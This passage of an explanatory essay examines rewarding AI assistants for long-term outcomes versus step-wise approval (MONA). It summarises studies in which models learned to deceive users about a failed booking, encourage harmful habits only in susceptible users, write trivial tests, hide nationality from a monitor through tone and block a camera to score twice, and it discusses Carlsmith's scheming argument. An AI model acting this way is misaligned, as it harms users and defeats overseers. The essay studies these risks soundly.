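The upper level selects only among the policies that the lower level produces. Suppose the shop trains three assistants with different weights on thumbs, and all three learn to praise whatever the customer already likes. They leave 44, 46 and 48 per cent of customers happy, compared with 50 per cent for the old assistant. With enough outcome data, the shop would correctly identify the best of the three, but switching to it would still lower the share of happy customers from 50 to 48 per cent.

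Including the old assistant in the family limits the harm if the new ones are worse. To improve on it, the shop needs members that differ in whatever the early rewards may mismeasure. It could train one without thumbs ratings, one to mention drawbacks, and one with a surrogate index built from returns and complaints as its reward. A larger family is more likely to contain a good assistant, but each member gets fewer of the 2,000 weekly answers.

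### The cost of an outcome test

Suppose 50 per cent of customers are happy with the old assistant's advice, and the shop hopes that a new one will raise this to 52 per cent. The number of answers it needs for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is about 9,800, or roughly 10,000 answers per version. Two versions need 20,000 between them, which means ten weeks of conversations. The last answers arrive thirty days later, so the test takes about 100 days.

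| Improvement to detect | Answers per version | Weeks of conversations | Days until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 | 39 | 305 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 10 | 99 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 | 1.6 | 41 |
| 50% to 60% | 400 | 0.4 | 33 |

The shop would need about 35 weeks of conversations to detect the same two-point improvement if it compared four new versions with the old one and allowed for the greater chance of a false alarm.

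Large platforms sometimes wait this long. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments last three days to three months, and that at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. They warn that long tests are expensive to maintain and may keep a better product from some users.

The shop may not need so much certainty. If two versions cost the same to run, it can pick the one with the better result. If their true rates were 50 and 52 per cent, it would pick the better version about 81 per cent of the time with one week's answers (1,000 for each version), and 96 per cent of the time with four weeks' answers.

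Individual replies are harder to compare than versions. A comparison of versions averages thousands of customers' answers, so differences between customers largely cancel out, but a single answer may depend more on the customer's temperament or a late delivery than on what the assistant wrote. To establish that one reply is two points better than another, the shop would need about 10,000 answers for each, and the assistant may never write either reply again.

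### Where to stop training

The family can also consist of versions saved at different points in one training run. Choosing among these helps with overoptimisation, which made version 12 of Meta's character model score well on learned rewards while users engaged with it less.

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

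$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ and disappears at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20, falls to 1.1 at 80 and reaches zero at about 148.

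*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty for drift raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so even with the penalty, the developer needs some true scores to find the peak.

Errors near the top of the proxy's scale do most of the harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated proxies that reversed the ranking of either the best or the worst responses. When a proxy misranked the best responses, performance could look acceptable at first and then collapse as the policy moved further from the original. A proxy that ranked the best responses correctly was good enough to guide training.

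### Updating the proxy and continuing

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use early stopping in a loop. They train a model against a proxy until the model's true quality falls, then stop and collect expert feedback on its current outputs. They use this feedback to update the proxy and start training again.

They tested this on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for AI alignment research proposals. Two stronger language models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for human experts and gave each story or plan a critique and a score out of 100. The model being trained served as the proxy by grading its own work.

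Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert labels. The table shows how much of that gain each proxy achieved and how many fewer labels it needed.

| Proxy | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Given the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Given a rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35%, 50 times fewer labels | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
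| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, lighter runs | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, heaviest run | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics required few resources but soon stopped helping, and for the plans they did no better than the original instructions. In the rubric runs, Ye and Benton checked for overoptimisation every 50 steps with about 100 expert labels. These checks and the choice between rubrics used most of the labels. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

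The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on scores, with as many labels as the run that used the most, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update. In the runs with fewer labels, a proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both.

The results are promising, but Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's taste may be easier for another language model to learn than a person's. They also found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

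In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) had the same difficulty over four rounds of training with small models and a gold reward model. Keeping the labels from every round and restarting from the original model each time worked best. When they instead continued from the latest policy with a sample of the labels, the policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover. Gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

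### When the true score takes weeks

Ye and Benton's expert answers immediately, but the shop has to wait for its customers. If the shop checked every 50 steps of a 500-step run, the waits alone would take 300 days. A check with 100 yes-or-no answers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it would detect only a very large fall.

The shop can't stop training at the right moment, but it can save versions of the model at several distances from the original and choose among them later. After the run, it would give each version to a random group of customers, wait a month, then keep the best version and use the results to update the proxy. Customers given the worst version would get bad advice for that month, so the groups should be small, and the shop should withdraw a version early if returns or complaints rise sharply.

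Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, describe how Meta also uses the waiting time to try new numerical settings, such as the weights in a recommender's scoring formula. One experiment measures a range of settings for about two weeks. Meanwhile, a series of experiments lasting a few days each tests other settings, which a statistical model selects by predicting their long-term effects from all the results so far. The process takes as long as one long experiment, and Feng and colleagues report that it cut the total time by over 60 per cent. Similar settings usually have similar effects, so each result also helps the model predict the effects of settings close to the one tested.

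The shop could tune the weights in feedback modification this way, though on a much smaller scale. Meta typically tests between 8 and 64 settings at once, and some of its experiments include millions of people. The short experiments are useful only if early effects help predict later ones. In one of Meta's tests, the best of three settings on the first day was no longer the best a week later.

Ye and Benton's lightest run of their loop for stories began with 3,000 labels and added 1,500 at each update. The shop could collect that many in a few weeks, but each would be less informative. Their expert's scores for the same story typically varied by only four or five points out of 100, and each came with a critique. On the same scale, a customer's yes or no has a standard deviation of about 50 points and comes without an explanation. Asking customers for their reasons would help, but the shop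 would probably still need many more labels.

If each round takes four weeks of conversations and a thirty-day wait, three rounds take almost six months. Wolf and colleagues could safely keep their old labels because their gold model never changed. But by the shop's third round, some first-round labels may come from conversations about winter coats it no longer sells.

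## Incentives created by longer-horizon rewards, and rewarding approval instead

Suppose the invented shop had enough thirty-day answers to train its assistant on them directly. Training would reinforce anything that raised the share of customers who say they are happy, whether it was better advice or a trick. The assistant could convince people that no coat is really warm in January, so that they expect less of the one they bought. If it also writes the follow-up message, it could ask a question that almost anyone would answer with a yes. If a second model scores the replies, the assistant could coax customers into phrasing that the second model scores too highly.

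Immediate rewards have the same weakness, but a thumbs-up given seconds after a reply leaves little time for anything but flattery. Over thirty days, the assistant may talk to a customer ten times, and the reward from the customer's final answer applies to everything it said in those conversations.

### Whose judgement counts

Most training methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper, $\theta_t$ is a person's state of mind at step $t$, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgements, and $R_\theta$ is the reward that someone in state $\theta$ would give to a step. The same action can then earn different rewards as the person's state changes, so the developer has to choose which state's rewards to add up.

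| Who judges every step | Total reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are at that step | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | It can pay to change the person early |
| The person as they were at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | The person can't change their mind |
| The person as they are at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Only the changed person's view counts |

In one toy example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the total of his ratings as he gives them, converting him is the better choice only over three or more steps. If only his final view counts, converting him is the best choice even with one step.

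The shop's follow-up question is closest to the last row of the table, because customers answer it with whatever standards they have after a month. The shop could instead write down what each customer wanted at the start and judge the purchase against that. But a customer may have good reasons to change their mind, and the assistant would get no reward for respecting those reasons. Carroll and colleagues also show that judging by someone's original wishes can lead a system to change the person. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would dislike the life once he had it.

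A shorter horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up reward) removes some of these incentives. A system can't learn a strategy that takes longer than its horizon to increase total reward, and influence often lowers reward before raising it. If changing a customer's standards lowers reward by ten units at once and then adds one unit a week, the total gain is positive only after the tenth week. But a short horizon can also leave out delayed harm. Clickbait raises engagement today and makes people distrust the recommendations later, so a system with a one-step horizon always chooses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

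They compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no AI system. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. These results are theoretical, and the numbers in the examples were chosen to illustrate them. The analysis describes what a perfect optimiser would do, and a language model trained on a few thousand noisy answers may never find the same strategies.

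### Models trained on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

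The test closest to a delayed outcome involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. They asked for advice, decided, and then gave feedback on the rest of the conversation. The researchers set up the simulator so that users who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. It had raised its later reward by changing what users did between getting advice and giving feedback. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice always turns out well in the short term.

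In another test, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

The most worrying result concerned users who asked for support with a harmful habit, such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them would reward the model for encouraging it. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while continuing to give everyone else sensible advice. With invented rewards, the arithmetic looks like this:

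| Whom the model encourages | Reward from the 2% | Reward from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| Everybody | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.116 |
| Only the 2% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.802 |

Targeting gives the highest reward but raises the average by only 0.01, so a developer who watches averages would hardly notice it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

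The remedies helped only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up to three-quarters of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

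These users were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible. The study also provides little evidence about long horizons. Nearly all the training covered one or two turns, and exploratory runs of up to ten steps were too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The prediction that longer horizons make manipulation worse is plausible, but these experiments did not confirm it.

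Evidence from real people supports a weaker claim. Wen and colleagues, in a study from the same period that Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers. Later reports of an OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, and of a Meta chatbot that said goodbye needlessly, suggest that real users' reactions can teach a model unwanted habits. Neither company reported a model that singled out susceptible users or changed what people wanted over several weeks.

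### Goals that outlast the reward

A model that manipulates customers to get better answers on day thirty is still pursuing a goal within the rewarded period. Training on long-term results might also produce a model with goals that extend beyond that period. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He defines an episode as the period whose consequences can affect the training update.

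For the shop, the episode would last thirty days. An assistant that sends a soothing message on day three so that the customer answers yes on day thirty is planning within the episode. An assistant that accepts fewer yes answers this month to make customers depend on it next year has a goal beyond the episode. Training penalises the second assistant because its plan earns less reward. Carlsmith points out that this holds whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month, since no update can depend on what happens after the episode ends.

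The penalty could miss a model that has a distant goal and behaves well throughout training to protect it. Such a model might work out that earning high rewards now keeps the goal from being trained away. Its rewards would look the same as those of a model whose only goal was to do the task.

Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make distant goals somewhat more likely. A model trained over a month gets more practice at reasoning about long-term consequences, and may more easily apply that reasoning to a goal with no end date. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to start optimising for the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. Even without distant goals, a longer episode makes a reward-seeking model more dangerous, because more plans can produce reward before the episode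 ends. If taking control of the scoring system required three weeks, a model could gain from it in a month-long episode but not in a five-minute one.

Waiting a year for each reward is impractical, so developers may use short episodes to train for long-term results. They score what the model does today by how likely it seems to lead to, say, a profit next year. Rewards from surrogate indices, value models and simulated aftermaths all work roughly like this. Carlsmith sees two main possibilities. The model may learn to score well on the assessment, in which case it has no long-term goal but will exploit the assessor's mistakes. Or it may come to care about next year's profit itself, which the developer wanted but which is also a goal that extends beyond the episode.

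If the assessor is accurate and hard to fool, a model that wants the profit will score as well as one that tries to game the assessment. But assessments of the future are less precise than observed results. An assessor may predict that a plan will make money in three years without being able to tell whether it will also harm other people. Two models with different long-term goals could then get the same rewards, and the developer might end up with the wrong one. The length of the episode also no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to look.

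Carlsmith supports his case with arguments rather than experiments, and he says which steps are speculative. The case gives developers a reason to examine what goals a model has learned, as well as how well it scores, but it doesn't show that a thirty-day reward for shopping advice would produce a scheming assistant.

### Rewarding each step for itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to get far-sighted behaviour without training on distant results. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

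In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action $a$ in state $s_i$ maximises the reward for that step plus everything expected afterwards:

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Under MONA, the best action maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. No later reward ever flows back to an earlier step, so the model gains nothing by preparing a trick that will pay off later.

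Suppose the shop's assistant writes the follow-up question before giving its advice. It can write a precise question, to which 60 per cent of customers will say yes, or a vague one, to which 95 per cent will. The overseer doesn't notice the difference and scores both questions 0.7.

| | Precise question | Vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the question | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Later reward | 0.60 | 0.95 |
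| Total that ordinary training uses for the question | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| Total that MONA uses for the question | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training pushes the assistant towards the vague question. With MONA, the assistant might still write a vague question by habit or by chance, but training wouldn't encourage it, even though the overseer failed to spot the problem.

As in MONA, a value model can give every turn its own reward, and setting $\lambda = 0$ stops later rewards from counting towards earlier turns. But MONA's foresight comes from an overseer, who should approve only actions whose purpose they understand. A value model learns from outcomes, so it may reward a trick that works even if nobody understands why.

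### Tests, camera tricks and loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. A language model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that weak code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on good tests that it hadn't written. The researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer at the start, because otherwise it had little left to learn.

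In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were too accurate to have come from the permitted information, but the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Under MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its performance.

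The monitor did not cause the model to use hints. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead to do the task, but for some range of planning lengths it still did so without blocking the camera.

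These experiments show that the method can remove a particular incentive in settings designed to contain it. The two settings with language models have only two steps each, far fewer than an assistant would take in a month of conversations.

### What MONA gives up

A model trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer scoring it at the time would have marked it down. In the shop, suppose that explaining how to wash a coat makes customers five percentage points more likely to be happy after a month, but the overseer thinks it is a waste of time. An assistant trained on thirty-day answers could eventually learn to give the explanation, whereas one trained with MONA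 would learn to leave it out.

Better-informed approval reduces this loss, but the more approval depends on results, the more it restores the incentive MONA was meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from safest to least safe. The shop example for each option is invented.

| Source of approval | In the shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | An expert asks whether this reply would help them serve the customer | Rules out plans the expert couldn't carry out |
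| The overseer predicts how useful the step is | An expert judges whether the reply will help | Rules out plans the expert can't follow |
| A stronger predictor | Traders bet on the thirty-day answer | Traders may foresee that a trick will work, and so reward it |
| A simulation that the overseer completes | The expert takes over the chat with a simulated customer | The reply may nudge the expert into completing the trick |
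| A simulation that the model completes | The assistant carries on with the simulated customer | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
| The real result | The customer's answer | Becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers tested a version of the simulated options in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as approval for the rewritten application. Once again, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy acted on it. The same risk applies to the rewards in the lower half of the table that are averaged over simulated conversations or given after a simulated aftermath.

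A developer can also compromise by adding up real rewards over the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. This gives the model more room to find both good plans and ways to game the reward. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring better monitoring. They expected MONA to matter once models could pursue plans that people couldn't follow, or in cases where a developer couldn't accept even rare hidden failures.

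People can't score every step, so the hardest practical question is whether a trained model can supply the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid with the camera. One simple classifier predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the difference between their outputs served as the approval.

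| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent trained with learned approval was not observed hacking, but it also usually failed at the task. This gave it little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each set-up once. He took the figures for ordinary training and exact approval from the data released with MONA. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the cheating back, so we don't yet know whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

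### Scoring a turn for signs of later well-being

For personal advice, Anderson and colleagues suggest a form of step-by-step reward that takes fewer resources. A judge would score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. For example, the judge would check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling it too early, invites the user to consider another person's point of view, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement.

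Suppose a user is hurt that her sister didn't invite her to a party and wants to stop speaking to her. One reply says that the sister clearly doesn't respect her and that cutting contact is the healthy choice. Another says that being left out hurts and that the reason isn't clear yet, then asks how the sister might describe what happened. The second reply has all three features and the first has none. A judge can score both replies without waiting to learn whether the sisters made up.

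This resembles approval in MONA, because the score depends on a general idea of what helps people rather than on what happened to this user. It also has the same weakness, since the score is only as good as that idea. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still have to validate the markers against outcomes that matter. The reviews they cite study how people's own perspective-taking and short-term emotions relate to their well-being. People who readily see other points of view tend to be happier, but that doesn't show that a chatbot's question will make someone happier.

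A convincing test would have to change the markers and measure the result. A developer could train two assistants that differ only in how much weight they give the markers, assign volunteers to them at random, and ask the volunteers weeks later whether they regret their decisions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, each group would need about 1,600 people. The developer should vary the markers one at a time where possible, because one might help while another does harm. It should also test different kinds of question separately, because helping a user live with uncertainty may be good advice when a friend hasn't replied but terrible advice when the user has chest pain.

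Passing such a test once wouldn't be enough, so the developer would need to repeat the follow-up with the trained model. After training on the markers, an assistant might end every reply by asking how the other person sees things, even when the question isn't useful. The judge would still give these replies full marks, but users would soon learn to ignore the question.

### The dispute over paternalism

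Critics of this approach object that people don't agree on what well-being is, so a developer who trains for it builds in contested values. They also warn that an assistant that pushes back for the user's own good can become coercive. To address these concerns, Anderson and colleagues propose a separate mode that people choose, rather than a new default. Users would also choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think things through with them or challenge them. When it disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence. Users could always overrule it or switch the mode off.

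They concede that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings, mode names and screen design all steer people. They say someone should audit those decisions too, and that developers should state publicly what each mode optimises for.

The reply addresses coercion well but is weaker on whose values count. Someone who turns on a coaching mode has agreed to be challenged, but not to a particular theory of what is good for them. The right to overrule the assistant also favours the user's present wishes over earlier ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Under the proposal from Anderson and colleagues, she would get the fast food. That respects her freedom, but an assistant that had talked her out of her health worries could then also claim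 to be following her wishes.

### When the overseer can be misled

The main objection to rewarding approval is that it depends on the overseer's forecast, which the model can influence. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the approval for the current step. A reply that makes the overseer too optimistic still earns more reward, so MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, and it isn't meant to. Asking the model to justify each action can help the overseer understand that action, but it also gives the model another chance to persuade the overseer.

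One response is to keep each step small enough for the overseer to check. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trick confined to one step is usually easier to notice than one spread over many, though they present this as a practical judgement, not a guarantee. They also recommend combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge on their own.

A customer who has just had a pleasant chat is a poor overseer, because the assistant has a lot of information about them and has shaped their expectations throughout the conversation. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. It can still learn tactics that work on most raters.

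Hindsight feedback makes it harder to win approval with false promises, but it also makes the reward depend on results again, which MONA was designed to avoid. Which risk is greater depends on what the assistant can do. If it answers questions about coats, a misleading sales pitch is the more likely problem, and hindsight is a sensible remedy. An assistant that manages a customer's purchases over several months has many more ways to arrange a result that looks good, so the case for approval is stronger.

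The shop could also keep real outcomes out of the reward and use them to check its overseers. If 50 per cent of customers say they are happy after the replies that overseers rate highest, compared with 60 per cent after the rest, the assistant may have learned to impress the overseers. The shop could then retrain or replace the overseers. But each time it selects overseers whose approval goes with customers saying they are happy, it again partly trains the assistant to get those answers, so it should do this sparingly and find out why the overseers were wrong.
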